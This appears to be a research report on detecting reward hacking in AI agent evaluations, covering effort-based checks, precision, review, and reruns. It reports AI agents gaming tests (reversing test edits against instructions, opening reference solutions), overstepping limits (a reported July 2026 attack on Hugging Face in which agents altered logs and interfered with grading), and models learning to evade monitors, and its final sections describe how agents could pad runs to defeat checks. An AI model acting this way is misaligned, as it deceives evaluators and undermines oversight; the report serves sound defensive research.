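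Hard-coding answers is different, although researchers sometimes call it memorisation too. In one setting of *SimHack* (2026), a model can pass by writing a program that returns the expected outputs for the examples in the prompt. This is reward hacking because the program doesn't solve the general problem.

### Hacks that follow an honest attempt

Some agents start honestly and hack only when that fails. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives an example from Claude Sonnet 3.7. Researchers had altered a test in the scikit-learn library so that no correct program could pass it. The agent found the real bug, fixed it, and confirmed the fix with its own script. It then ran the official tests, saw one fail, and worked out that the test was wrong. It reversed the faulty test despite an instruction not to modify the tests. The run therefore included all the work of an honest solution as well as the hack.

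The resources such a run uses depend on when the agent switches. The table shows how often a cut-off of −1.96 would flag the run if an honest pass uses 100 units, the hack uses 10, and the spread is 0.29.

| Honest work before the hack | Total cost | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 30 units | 40 units | 88% |
| 60 units | 70 units | 23% |
| 100 units | 110 units | 1% |

Honest runs have a 2.5% chance of being flagged, so an agent that hacks after a full honest attempt is less likely to be flagged than one that never hacks.

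It is hard to say how common last-resort hacks are. In *ImpossibleBench*, agents that could submit several times, with feedback after each failure, cheated on 38% of one set of impossible tasks. With only one submission, they cheated on 33%. The increase is consistent with failure encouraging hacking, but agents cheated almost as often without the extra submissions. Some agents with one submission may also have cheated only after failing, since they could run the tests before submitting.

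Letting agents report a faulty task and end the run had a much larger effect on some models. GPT-5's cheating rate on faulty tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. So GPT-5 and o3 may have cheated largely because they had no acceptable way to give up, although the new instruction also made it clearer that the evaluator didn't want them to pass by cheating.

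Hack rates also rise with difficulty in games where researchers can control the difficulty. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave agents three puzzles at five difficulty levels, along with an exploitable bug and a folder containing the solution. Most of the five models hacked more at the harder levels, though each combination of model, puzzle and level had only ten runs. METR (2026) similarly reports that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have completed them.

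A higher hack rate on hard tasks doesn't show that the agents tried honestly first. They may have judged the task too hard at the start and hacked right away, which would take little time and few resources. In Roth and colleagues' terminal tasks, many of the first hacks came early. Harder tasks don't always take longer to do honestly, either. Roth, Samanta and colleagues made the word game Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, which shortens an honest game.

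An agent may also switch to a hack because the honest method is too slow. Claude Opus 5 had to crack an encrypted file's password and began testing a long list of common passwords. It estimated that this would take hours, so it opened the reference solution to see which method the task's creator had used. That method was much quicker. Its prompt included a warning not to exploit leaked information, but it reasoned that looking up the method was different from looking up the answer. This hack probably saved a lot of elapsed time but few tokens, since an agent generates little text while a password program runs.

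An agent with memory can spread the work of finding a hack over several tasks. Roth, Samanta and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. The models often played several games before their first hack, and after that they almost always hacked again. The game in which an agent discovers the hack could be long, and later games could be short because the agent already knows where to look. An evaluator who checks only the average length of the ten games might miss this change.

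### Small hacks in long runs

HackBench, also from Li and colleagues, tests whether language models can find the exact commands that make up a hack. It contains 169 hacked runs on 13 machine-learning research tasks. The median run has 264 commands, only one of which is part of the hack. The median share of hacking commands per run is 0.6%, though it reaches 31.5% in one run.

In such a run, even a useful hack may barely change the total. If that one command saved the agent from running 30 others, the run would be only about 10% shorter than an honest one, well within the normal variation between runs. Finding the hack by reading is also difficult. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored about 0.65 on a measure that combines the share of hacking commands it found with the share of commands it flagged that were hacks.

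But the 0.6% may not be typical of real hacks. In 128 of the 169 runs, Li and colleagues created the hack by inserting commands into an otherwise unmodified run and updating the later outputs to match. Those runs kept all their original work, so the hack could only make them longer. A comparison of effort would have to use the other 41 runs, which contain hacks that agents carried out on their own.

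The share of commands is also a poor measure of how much effort a hack saves. One command that writes a false results file can replace hours of training.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case in which agents used far more resources to hack than they needed to. On July 8, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark where each agent must attack a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a flag. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw could not be exploited. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could exchange messages through a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

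The agents took less than four hours to work out how ExploitGym generated its flags, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. They could then produce the correct flag for any task. If they had simply submitted those flags, many runs might have used few resources for such difficult tasks.

Instead, the agents kept working for days. The ExploitGym paper had led them to believe that the scorer would check their records and reject any flag not obtained by the intended route. They tried to replace the target programs with weaker ones, alter their logs and interfere with the grading. About 1,200 agents took part in the message board, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. According to METR, OpenAI had not included the check the agents feared, so the scorer would have accepted the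 flags.

A check for passes with unusually low time or resource use would not have caught these agents while they were still working. An evaluator could also look for runs with unusually high use, but many honest agents spend a long time on hard tasks, especially when they fail. Knowing which tasks are impossible would be more useful, since any pass on one of those must be a hack, regardless of the time or resources used.

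The resources used in a single run can also be misleading when agents cooperate. One agent joined the board about ten hours after it began and received a file of research from another agent with the same task. It could have obtained the flag with little effort, because others had already done the work of discovery. Other agents deliberately ended their own runs to learn how the scorer responded, so their runs may have been short even though the overall effort used a great deal of resources. To measure the total, an evaluator would have to add up the resources used by all the agents that shared information.

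### Which hacks should be cheap

The table sorts hacks by their expected time and resource use compared with an honest pass on the same task. Most of the examples come from the list of hack types that Li and colleagues used for HackBench. The expected values are inferences from how each hack works, because there are no published measurements.

| Hack | Expected cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copying an answer found early in the run | Lower | The agent skips most of the work |
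| Presenting saved predictions from earlier methods as a new method | Lower | The agent develops nothing new |
| Writing false results files | Much less tool time, somewhat fewer tokens | The experiment never runs, but the agent may already have written the code |
| Using a smaller model than the task requires | Less tool time, similar tokens | The agent writes much the same code |
| Reporting the best saved version of a model instead of the final one | About the same | The training still runs in full |
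| Changing the grader to count only the best of several trials | About the same or slightly higher | All the trials still run, and the agent also edits the grader |
| Adding the test data to the training data | About the same or higher | The model has more data to train on |
| Hacking after a complete honest attempt | Higher | The agent pays for both |
| Studying the scorer or disguising the hack | Potentially much higher | This work has no equivalent in an honest run |

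A check on total tokens is useful mainly for the first two rows. False results and smaller models are easier to detect from tool time. Neither measure is likely to help when an agent reports only its best result, so the evaluator has to compare the report with everything the agent ran.

The timing of a hack can matter more than its type. Copying an answer belongs in the first row if the agent finds the answer immediately, but near the bottom if the agent finds it after hours of failure. An evaluator who knows when a hack occurred could compare the agent's effort after that point with the work honest agents typically still had to do.

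### Data for a direct comparison

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published comparison of the lengths of hacked and honest runs on the same task. Several existing datasets could provide one.

The most promising dataset is probably the set of 2,225 terminal runs from Roth and colleagues. Five models each attempted the same 89 tasks under five prompts, which ranged from no warning to an explicit ban on opening the folder with the solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 30 tasks with no warning, and in none under a prompt that prohibited access to solutions or tests. Unless a run failed to complete, each of those 30 hacked runs therefore has a matching run by the same model on the same task without that hack.

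If both runs passed in only half of those pairs, 15 pairs would remain. With a spread of 0.29, a 40% reduction would give an expected z of about 4.8, so researchers should be able to detect it. They would have to check that the warning didn't change how much effort the model used, perhaps by comparing tasks where it never hacked under either prompt. They would also have to look for hacks that the file watchers missed.

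Terminal Wrench, by Bercovich and colleagues, could provide another comparison because it includes 1,216 honest solutions by agents that had the same instructions as the hacking agents to look for exploits.

*SimHack* has many more attempts per problem, but they are individual answers to programming questions, not long agent runs. Before any training on the loopholes, a model attempts each problem 1,024 times in one setting and 256 times in the other, and each attempt is labelled as a hack, correct or neither. If a problem had 100 hacked and 100 correct answers and the spread was 0.6, researchers could detect a difference in typical length of about 15%. They should separate out the hacks in which the model writes a working solution and also weakens the test, because those answers may well be longer than honest ones.

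Artificial runs are less suitable. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Claude Code wrote both the hacked and the honest conversations under instructions that included length limits. Any difference between the two would reflect how Claude Code writes such examples, which may have little to do with how much effort real hacks save.

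## False alarms and how a flag is confirmed

Even if hacked runs take less effort than honest ones, a check on effort will flag some honest runs too. An evaluator who treats every flag as proof of hacking could make a score less accurate. The size of this problem depends on the check's detection rate, its false positive rate, and how common hacking is.

### How precision depends on the amount of hacking

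Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 passing runs, 5% of them hacked, and uses a check with a detection rate of 44% and a false positive rate of 5%. The check will flag 22 of the 50 hacked runs and about 48 of the 950 honest ones. Its precision is 32%, so a flagged run is more likely to be honest than hacked. If half the passing runs are hacked, the same check will flag 220 hacked runs and 25 honest ones, and its precision rises to 90%.

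The general rule is:

hacked flags ÷ honest flags = (hacked passes ÷ honest passes) × (detection rate ÷ false positive rate)

For this check, the last ratio is 0.44/0.05, or 8.8. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of a hack by 8.8, and precision reaches 50% when about 10% of passes are hacked.

Real evaluations fall on both sides of that point. Hamin and Edelman report that at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs and 4.8% of its CVE-Bench logs contained a success due to cheating. The rates among passes alone would be higher. In Kouremetis's cybersecurity tests, cheating accounted for 37.1% of passes. If 0.3% of passes were hacked, the check would find about one hack per 1,000 passes and raise 50 false alarms. At 37.1%, its precision would be 84%.

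A detector that reads what the agent wrote can have the same problem. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) cites METR's finding that GPT-5 hacked in 18 of 789 runs. METR's monitor missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. At those rates, it would catch 15 of the 18 hacks and raise about 35 false alarms.

Precision can also fall when models improve. If the newest models are far less likely to cheat, as Cawley reports, a larger share of the runs the same check flags will be false alarms. If the share of hacked runs dropped from 5% to 0.5%, the precision in the first example would drop from 32% to 4%.

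An evaluator can estimate how common hacking is from the share of passes that the check flags. In the first example, the check flags 6.95% of passes. Subtracting the 5% false positive rate and dividing by the difference between the true and false positive rates (0.39) gives the correct figure of 5%. But if the evaluator wrongly believed that the false positive rate was 6%, the estimate would be 2.5%. Reading a random sample of runs is slower but doesn't depend on knowing the check's error rates.

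### Screening thousands of runs

If the lognormal model is exactly right, about one honest run in 740 will fall at least three standard deviations below its expected resource use. An evaluator who screens 10,000 honest runs should therefore expect about 14 such runs.

The number of false alarms rises if very low resource use is more common than the evaluator assumes. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 runs are on tasks where resource use varies twice as much as assumed. A run on one of these tasks only has to be 1.5 true standard deviations below average to cross the cut-off. About 67 of these runs will do so, along with 12 of the other 9,000, making 79 false alarms. There could be far more if the baseline doesn't suit a model that works quickly without cheating.

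A stricter cut-off improves precision but misses more hacks. Suppose there are also 100 hacked runs, hacks save 40% on average, and the spread is 0.29, as in Smékal's repeated runs. A cut-off that flags 5% of honest runs would catch 55 of the hacks and raise 500 false alarms. The three-standard-deviation cut-off would catch only 11 hacks but raise only 14 false alarms.

The evaluator could keep the chance of any false alarm in 10,000 runs below 5% by setting the cut-off at about 4.4 standard deviations, which would flag only runs that used less than 28% of the typical resources. The check would still catch most runs like those in which Smékal supplied the finished fix, but almost none of the hacks that reduce resource use by 40%.

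Checking several measures also adds false alarms. If an evaluator tests tokens, steps, tool calls and elapsed time separately, each with a false positive rate of 5%, between 5% and 20% of honest runs will get at least one flag. The share will be near the bottom of that range if the four measures rise and fall together.

### Detection without the reasoning text

There are no published detection rates for checks on agents' time or cost, so the closest measurements are for detectors that are given an agent's commands but not its reasoning.

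The hacking agents in *Terminal Wrench* had instructions to look for exploits. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read each run and give it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The table shows GPT-5.4's detection rate when the cut-off score is set to flag 5% of legitimate runs.

| What the judge saw | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning and actions | 82% |
| Reasoning rewritten to remove mentions of hacking, and actions | 62% |
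| Actions and their results only | 44% |

The fall from 82% to 44% probably overstates how much an agent's own reasoning helps, because the full records also contained the instruction to hack. Belenky and colleagues found that the rewritten reasoning still referred to that instruction in 34% of runs. After they removed those runs, GPT-5.4 caught 71% of the hacks in their test set, so those references don't seem to explain its success.

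The judge can also raise false alarms because it reacts to talk of hacking. Belenky and colleagues found that it gave a median suspicion score of 0.94 to runs in which agents were told to hack but did not pass by hacking, compared with 0.05 for runs without the instruction. Some of the agents told to hack may have tried and failed, but others had solved the task legitimately.

The small model that Belenky and colleagues trained without the reasoning text caught 23% of hacks at a 5% false positive rate. The hacks it caught tended to include commands that inspected the grader, such as searches for files with "check" or "verify" in their names. The ones it missed mostly used ordinary commands for listing and reading files.

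Adding the actions-only model to a version that also read the reasoning brought little benefit. On 500 test runs, 167 of them hacked, the version with reasoning caught 143 hacks. The actions-only model caught 7 more but wrongly flagged 43 honest runs that the other version had cleared. A weak effort check could likewise add few catches and many false alarms if it mostly finds hacks that a text monitor already catches.

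These detectors examine the agent's commands, so their rates don't apply to a check based on time or resource use. A token count might reveal a short hack that used only ordinary commands, but it would miss an obvious attack on the grader if the run was long.

The language model in *BenchShield* that judged runs without records from the grader's side did much worse. It caught 35% of the hacked runs and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest ones, so a flag from this judge would be evidence against a hack.

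The sample was only 40 runs, and *BenchShield* focuses on tasks where a verdict depends on what happened inside the grader. The judge also had to answer yes or no, whereas Bercovich and colleagues could choose a cut-off that limited false alarms. Still, the difference between the two results shows that it is risky to assume a detection rate from one benchmark will hold on another.

The next table gives the precision for the three detection rates of 82%, 44% and 23%, all at a false positive rate of 5%.

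| Share of passes hacked | 82% detection | 44% detection | 23% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| 5% | 46% | 32% | 19% |
| 20% | 80% | 69% | 53% |
| 50% | 94% | 90% | 82% |

When hacking is rare, most flags are false even with the best of these detectors.

### Using a flag to choose runs for review

Low precision matters much less if a flag only sends a run to a reviewer. Testing programmes follow a similar rule when they require other evidence before penalising an examinee. In the first example, reviewing the 70 flagged runs would uncover 22 hacks, compared with three or four from reviewing 70 randomly chosen passes.

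CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how CAISI began with deliberately "overzealous" model reviewers, which flagged anything that might be cheating, such as any internet search. People then checked the flags and used their findings to refine the reviewers' instructions. An effort check could serve as another broad filter, with a looser cut-off than an evaluator would use to accuse a model of cheating.

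CAISI found that its model reviewers were more reliable when they knew the intended solution and whether the run had passed, and when they had examples of what not to flag. The reviewers also had to cite the message numbers behind each flag, so that a person could go straight to the relevant part of a long run. An effort check can't locate that part, because a low total doesn't show which command to examine. A person checking the flag would have to read from the beginning or ask a model reviewer where to look.

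CAISI combines the judgements of several models, partly because disagreements expose unclear rules. The detector for the GSO benchmark instead takes a majority vote of several independent verdicts from GPT-5, according to *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*. Repeated votes reduce random errors, but a single model may make the same mistake every time. The detector's developers tuned it by manually checking hundreds of the hacks it detected.

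Reviewers should also read some unflagged runs. In the first example, the 930 unflagged passes still contain 28 hacks, more than the check flagged. Late hacks are especially easy to miss, and among 314 hacked runs that *BenchShield*'s annotators studied, the median first successful hack came 76% of the way through. Mixing flagged and unflagged runs without labelling them would also keep reviewers from expecting a hack just because a run used little time or few resources.

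Some hacks are easier to recognise when several runs are compared. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues built Meerkat, a system that groups similar runs and has an agent search the groups for suspicious patterns. On Cybench, it led them to cheating in 16 of the 464 successful runs they examined (3.4%), about four times the rate in earlier audits.

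Meerkat's advantage over a monitor that judged each run separately was less consistent on labelled data. On groups of 100 runs from *ImpossibleBench*, Meerkat with the Qwen3.5 model scored 0.89 for average precision (a summary of precision across different cut-offs), compared with 0.79 for the monitor. On a set of hacked and honest coding conversations, Meerkat scored 0.48 and the monitor scored 0.52. Both scored 0.76 on the same coding data in groups of 10, where hacks were a larger share.

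An evaluator could apply the same idea to effort flags by checking what the low-effort passes on a task have in common. If six of them opened the same configuration file and the higher-effort passes didn't, a reviewer could start by inspecting that file.

### Closing the loophole and running the task again

Once reviewers have found a possible loophole, the evaluator can close it and have the same model attempt the task again. CAISI lists ways to close loopholes, including deleting files that reveal the solution, removing a project's version history, restricting internet access and resetting the tests before grading.

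The new attempts should use the same prompt, harness and limits as the original. One failure is weak evidence of reward hacking, because models don't solve hard tasks every time. A model that can solve a task without the loophole in 30% of attempts will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, and ten times in a row about 3% of the time. Rerunning the original version too gives a fairer comparison. If the model passes nine times out of ten with the loophole and one time out of ten without it, the passes very probably depended on the loophole.

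Resource use on the repaired task can also help check a flag. If the model passes using about the same resources as before, the flag was probably a false alarm caused by an efficient model or an inaccurate baseline. If it passes but needs five times as many tokens, the original run warrants closer review.

Reruns show what a model can do and how much it benefits from a loophole, but not what happened in the original run. *BenchShield* describes a task in which agents had to match billing records belonging to the same customer. One agent wrote a program that did this from the supplied data, while another downloaded the hidden answers from a public website. Both got full marks. A model that passes a rerun of the repaired task could still have copied the answers in the original run.

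Repairs can also break honest solutions. CAISI found that agents used the internet mostly to install software packages, so cutting off all access could make some tasks impossible. It now runs coding evaluations offline but allows package installation and approved websites in cybersecurity evaluations. An evaluator can check for this problem by running the reference solution on the repaired task.

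*BenchShield* sorts loopholes into seven categories and examines which ones standard isolation methods would close. In four of the categories, moving the grader into a separate environment would have closed the loophole in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks. None of the methods helped when the grader treated an error as a success or checked for the wrong thing, so those cases require a better grader.

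### Held-out tests

For programming tasks, an evaluator can run the submitted code on tests that the agent never saw. A program that only returns the expected outputs for the visible tests should fail. Running these tests usually takes less compute than repeating the whole run, and it examines the original submission.

Gabor and colleagues held back up to ten tests for each of 154 difficult programming problems. Among the submissions from three coding agents, 14 passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these were hacks, so an evaluator who labeled all 14 as hacks would have been wrong about half of them. Three others were partial methods that happened to suit the visible tests. The remaining four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, and each failed only one hidden test.

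Passing the hidden tests doesn't rule out reward hacking. Three of Claude Code's partial methods passed them all because the tests didn't cover enough cases. A copied reference solution would also pass, because it is correct.

The tests used to confirm a flag also have to stay hidden from the agent. While METR was evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. Confirmation tests should therefore run only after the agent has finished, on a machine it can't reach.

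### Records from outside the agent's workspace

An agent's own log can omit the part of a hack that happens during grading. In one of *BenchShield*'s examples, an agent had to write a program that made a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. Its program also rewrote the robot's description so that the parts had almost no mass, which let nearly any movement pass. The agent only edited its own files, and the robot changed later, when the grader ran the program.

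*BenchShield* therefore records events on the evaluator's side, including what the agent could read or change, what it gave the grader, and where the final score came from. It checks these records with fixed rules and uses language models for questions the rules can't settle, such as whether the submitted program does the intended work. The language-model check caught the robot hack.

The researchers tested the system on 144 combinations of task and run type. Some runs used the reference solution, in others an agent worked honestly on a task with a loophole, and the rest replayed known hacks.

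| Type of run | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest run with a loophole available | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Replayed hack | 50 | 2 | 8 |

The system gave a verdict in 126 cases, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. It never certified a hack as clean, but it accused 3 of the 50 honest agents that had a loophole available. If 5% of passes were hacked, that false positive rate and a detection rate of 50 in 60 would give a precision of about 42%, meaning that more than half of the accusations would be false. This estimate is rough because it rests on three false accusations, but a person should still review the accusations when hacking is rare.

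The rule-based part takes less than two minutes per run and doesn't need a language model. The full analysis costs $5 to $10 per run, so analyzing 1,000 passes would cost $5,000 to $10,000, while analyzing only the 70 flagged passes in the first example would cost $350 to $700. The evaluator still has to record the events for every run, because nobody knows in advance which runs the effort check will flag.

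### How to report confirmed hacks and unresolved flags

A confirmed hack should not count as a pass. METR counts detected attempts as failures. CAISI suggests that evaluators might discard the affected runs if cheating is rare and have the scoring system mark them as failures if it is common.

Counting a hack as a failure measures how often the model completed the task as intended. Discarding the run is sound only if the remaining runs show how the model would have done without hacking. That is doubtful if models hack mostly on hard tasks, because discarding those runs leaves an easier test, as it did in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting hacks as failures is therefore the better default, though it may understate what the model could have done without hacking.

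An unresolved flag is different because nobody has shown that the run was hacked. *BenchShield* reports the task result separately from its verdict on the run, which can be "inconclusive". An evaluator could similarly leave the pass in the main score and show how much the score would change if every unresolved flag were a hack.

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 runs. Reviewers confirm that 10 of the passes were hacks and can't decide about another 8.

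| Treatment | Score |
|---|---|
| Count every pass | 60% |
| Discard confirmed hacks and keep unresolved passes | 56% |
| Count confirmed hacks as failures and keep unresolved passes | 50% |
| Count both as failures | 42% |

The evaluator would report 50%, with 42% as the lower figure. If a rival model scored 46%, the 8 unresolved runs could change the ranking, so reruns would be worthwhile.

Whether to count every suspected run or only the confirmed ones affected the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Stein and colleagues found that the harness of the top entry, which had a pass rate of 81.8%, had loaded a file of extra instructions that contained the answers to two tasks. They confirmed 9 passing runs in which the file contained the answer, but 110 of the 364 passing runs mentioned the file. When they replaced the results of all the runs that mentioned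 it with those of the next-best entry using the same model, the pass rate fell to 71.7% and the entry dropped to 14th place. Counting only the 9 confirmed runs as failures would have given about 79.8%. In many of the other runs, the file seems to have contained ordinary advice, so the 71.7% figure also replaces many results that were only suspected of cheating.

Evaluators also need a rule for hacks that didn't affect the result. In Gabor and colleagues' tests, Gemini edited a test script, but its program was correct and passed the original script as well. Recording the edit while keeping the pass would most accurately reflect its programming ability. METR's practice of failing detected attempts is stricter and easier to apply, since reviewers don't have to decide whether each attempt changed the result.

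Reviewers can also confirm only the hacks that the check found. If they confirm 22 hacks among 1,000 passes and the detection rate is 44%, the true number is probably closer to 50. An evaluator could publish that estimate alongside the main score, but should not use it to fail particular runs. The estimate's accuracy depends on the detection rate, which ideally comes from a random sample of the evaluator's own runs.

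To let readers judge the result, an evaluator should publish the cut-off and how many runs were flagged, manually reviewed and left unresolved. CAISI also recommends sharing the run records or, if that isn't possible, describing the settings and review method. The evaluator should set the same rules for every model before seeing the scores. If a review leads to a repaired task, every model should attempt the new version. Otherwise, the flagged model would face a harder test than the others, some of which may have used the same loophole but spent too much time or too many resources to be flagged.

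## How agents could defeat effort checks

Once evaluators flag passes for using too little time or too few tokens, a hack that uses more of them is less likely to be caught. An agent could deliberately make a hacked run look normal. Training could also reinforce the hacks that a check misses, even if the model never reasons about the check. Developers could also adjust a system until it gets past a check they know about. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether any of these would defeat a time or token check. The nearest evidence comes from studies of how well models predict their own resource use and of what happens to other detectors during training.

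### Disguise, training and tuning

An agent that deliberately disguises a hack must know or suspect that someone will examine its effort. In the closest documented case, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, some agents tried to alter their logs, but they were hiding how they got their flags rather than how little work they had done.

Training can have the same effect without anyone planning it. Suppose 90% of a model's hacks halve the cost of a run, and the other 10% come after a full honest attempt. If costs vary as much as they did in Smékal's repeated runs, a check would flag about 66% of the cheap hacks and 1% of the expensive ones. If developers discard the flagged runs and train on the remaining passes, the expensive hacks make up 24% of the hacks in the training data. If the model then hacks in those proportions, two more rounds of filtering and training raise their share to 73%.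 Real training is less tidy, but it would still favour the expensive hacks.

Developers are better placed than the agent to defeat an effort check because they can see what normal effort looks like from logs of many honest runs. They could change the harness so that every run takes longer, or release whichever version gets the fewest flags. This need not be dishonest, since a harness that makes the agent test its work twice uses more tokens but may also produce better programs. A developer who picks the version with the best score after removing flagged runs is also selecting for hacks that the check misses, perhaps without realising it.

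### Which measures are easy to inflate

Elapsed time, tokens, steps and money are all easy to inflate. Even a trivial change can affect the length of a model's reasoning. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that, on school-level mathematics problems, reasoning beginning with "Okay" or "Alright" was substantially longer than reasoning with other common openings. The difference remained when the researchers forced the model to start with a particular word.

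TRACE measures how early the reasoning is sufficient to pass, which is harder to disguise. Suppose a hacking model writes a 1,000-token response, and its forced answers always fail before the 200-token point and always pass after it. Its TRACE score is 0.80. Padding the end of the response to 2,000 tokens raises the score to 0.90, which makes the hack look more suspicious.

Honest models pad their reasoning too, which makes TRACE less useful. In an example from *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026), a model reached the correct answer after 500 tokens and then wrote 452 unnecessary ones. By the same calculation, that honest response would score about 0.47.

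Records that the agent can't alter are the hardest to defeat by padding. If a file watcher records that the agent opened the reference solution, running another hundred commands won't remove the entry. Extra work also won't make an impossible running time look plausible, although tampering with the timer might. These records are reliable only if the agent can't get past the barriers protecting them, and the agents in the July attack got past several barriers that OpenAI had expected to hold.

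### Whether a model knows what a task should cost

To imitate an honest run, an agent needs to know roughly what time and resources the task normally requires. *A bivariate lognormal response-time model for the detection of collusion* (van der Linden, 2009) argues that examinees would struggle to fake realistic times because they would need the same kind of knowledge. Current evidence suggests that models are poor at estimating these requirements.

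Bai and colleagues had eight models estimate their own token use on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Each model could inspect the code and run commands before estimating, but could not attempt a fix. The highest correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so the estimates explained about 15% of the variation. Every model underestimated its use, especially of input tokens. An agent that padded a hacked run up to its own estimate would therefore tend to stop before it had used as many tokens as a real attempt.

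Making the estimate also uses tokens. GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many tokens on the estimate as the task itself took, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many as the task. If a hacked run included that much investigation, its token use would no longer look low, whatever the estimate was.

Models are no better at estimating time. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks. GPT-5 typically overestimated by a factor of about six and GPT-4o by a factor of nearly four, while the estimates of two small open models did not correlate significantly with the actual times. Garikaparthi also chose 11 pairs of tasks in which the one labelled harder finished sooner. GPT-5 picked the slower task in only two pairs, which suggests that it was judging by apparent difficulty. On six longer tasks with tools,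 the estimates were off by a factor of 5 to 10.

A model doesn't perceive how long it takes to generate text, and the time depends on hardware it can't observe. But an agent with a command shell can usually read the computer's clock, so it could track elapsed time even if it couldn't predict the total.

Models are also overconfident in their estimates. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' forecasts with those of a separate program trained on records of earlier runs. The ranges agents gave before starting a task should have contained the actual total 90% of the time, but did so only 52.7% of the time. The program's ranges contained it 82% of the time.

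The program's best estimates were not much better than the agent's at that stage. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, the program's average error was 144,000 tokens, compared with 152,000 for the agent. Once the run was under way, the program's error fell to 80,000 and the agent's only to 126,000. So an evaluator who has runs of other tasks, but none of this one, may not be able to predict its normal token use much better than the agent can at the start.

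One counterexample comes from a different kind of model. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) studied a model that drafts a whole response at once and refines it in several passes, instead of writing one token after another. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, the model had settled on a length of at most about 55 tokens after the first pass, before it had settled on the words. The final response had 50 tokens. Predicting the length of a short answer is much easier than predicting the resources a long run with tools will use.

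None of these studies tested the strongest current models, and Bai and colleagues found that estimates improved with each generation of Claude Sonnet. An agent may also be able to look up a task's normal cost. Bai and colleagues published all their runs, so the typical cost of each SWE-bench Verified task is public and could end up in a model's training data. Using private tasks would avoid this problem.

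### How accurate the imitation has to be

An agent doesn't need a precise estimate to get past a loose check. With a spread of 0.29 and a cut-off of −1.96, the check flags only runs that use less than 56% of the typical effort. Suppose an agent pads every hacked run to match its estimate of the effort an honest run would take, and the estimates are right on average with a spread of 0.6. The check would flag about 17% of these runs. If the estimates averaged half the true value, with the same spread, it would flag about 58%.

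A cautious agent could use more time or resources than passing the check requires, because the check flags only low use. An exam-taker who waits too long on one question has less time for the others, but an agent's limits may be far above what the task needs.

The pattern across tasks could still expose poor imitation. Over 20 tasks, the residuals of the padded runs in this example would have a spread of about 0.6. An honest agent with a spread of 0.29 would practically never produce that. But if errors in the evaluator's baseline raised the spread for honest agents to 0.6, the padded runs would have a spread of about 0.8. A cut-off that flagged 5% of honest agents would catch about 61% of agents that padded this way.

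### When a detector becomes part of training

OpenAI researchers showed in 2025 that training a model against a detector can teach it to hide from that detector. They used a language model to monitor a reasoning model's chain of thought and made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. According to Wang and colleagues, who developed TRACE, strong pressure of this kind led the reasoning model to keep hacking while hiding its intent when it wrote out its reasoning.

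Later experiments have tested other detectors. In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with a prompt that allowed shortcuts. A passing solution earned a reward of 1, minus a penalty based on a detector's suspicion score. Without the penalty, 82% to 91% of the passing solutions were cheats.

One detector used word frequencies in the final files. At first, given one cheating solution and one honest one, it gave the cheating one a higher suspicion score 96% of the time. By step 240 of training, this had fallen to 14%. The model had largely stopped writing comments in its cheating solutions, and 339 of 344 of these solutions got a low suspicion score. Cheating rose again to 46% of passing solutions.

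HackTrace, which reads the model's internal activity, kept working. With a strong penalty, it reduced cheating to 1–5% of passes and raised honest passes from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. A penalty of at most half the reward for passing was too small, because a detected cheat still earned at least 0.5 while an honest failure earned nothing. After 120 steps at that setting, 81% of passes were cheats, about the same as with no penalty.

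A detector can work even if it reads only the model's output. Jiang and colleagues also trained against a detector that examined the structure of the code and tests, and any expected outputs copied into them. Only 1.2% of passes were cheats, and the model had not learned to evade the detector after 240 steps. The word-frequency detector probably failed because the model could change its wording while still taking the shortcut.

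*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, November 2026) is less encouraging about internal activity. Wong and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could overwrite the function that ran the tests, though the prompt did not encourage this. They penalised responses that either a language model judge or a probe (a small classifier that reads internal activity) flagged as suspicious. Most training runs still ended in habitual hacking.

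With the probe, the model first learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Later, its internal activity also shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score. With the judge, the model learned to add plausible justifications. It wrote explanations after the code in 5% of hacks without the judge and 29% with it. The model wrote no chain of thought in this study, so it had nowhere to write out a plan to deceive the monitor. This is good evidence that evasion doesn't require such a plan.

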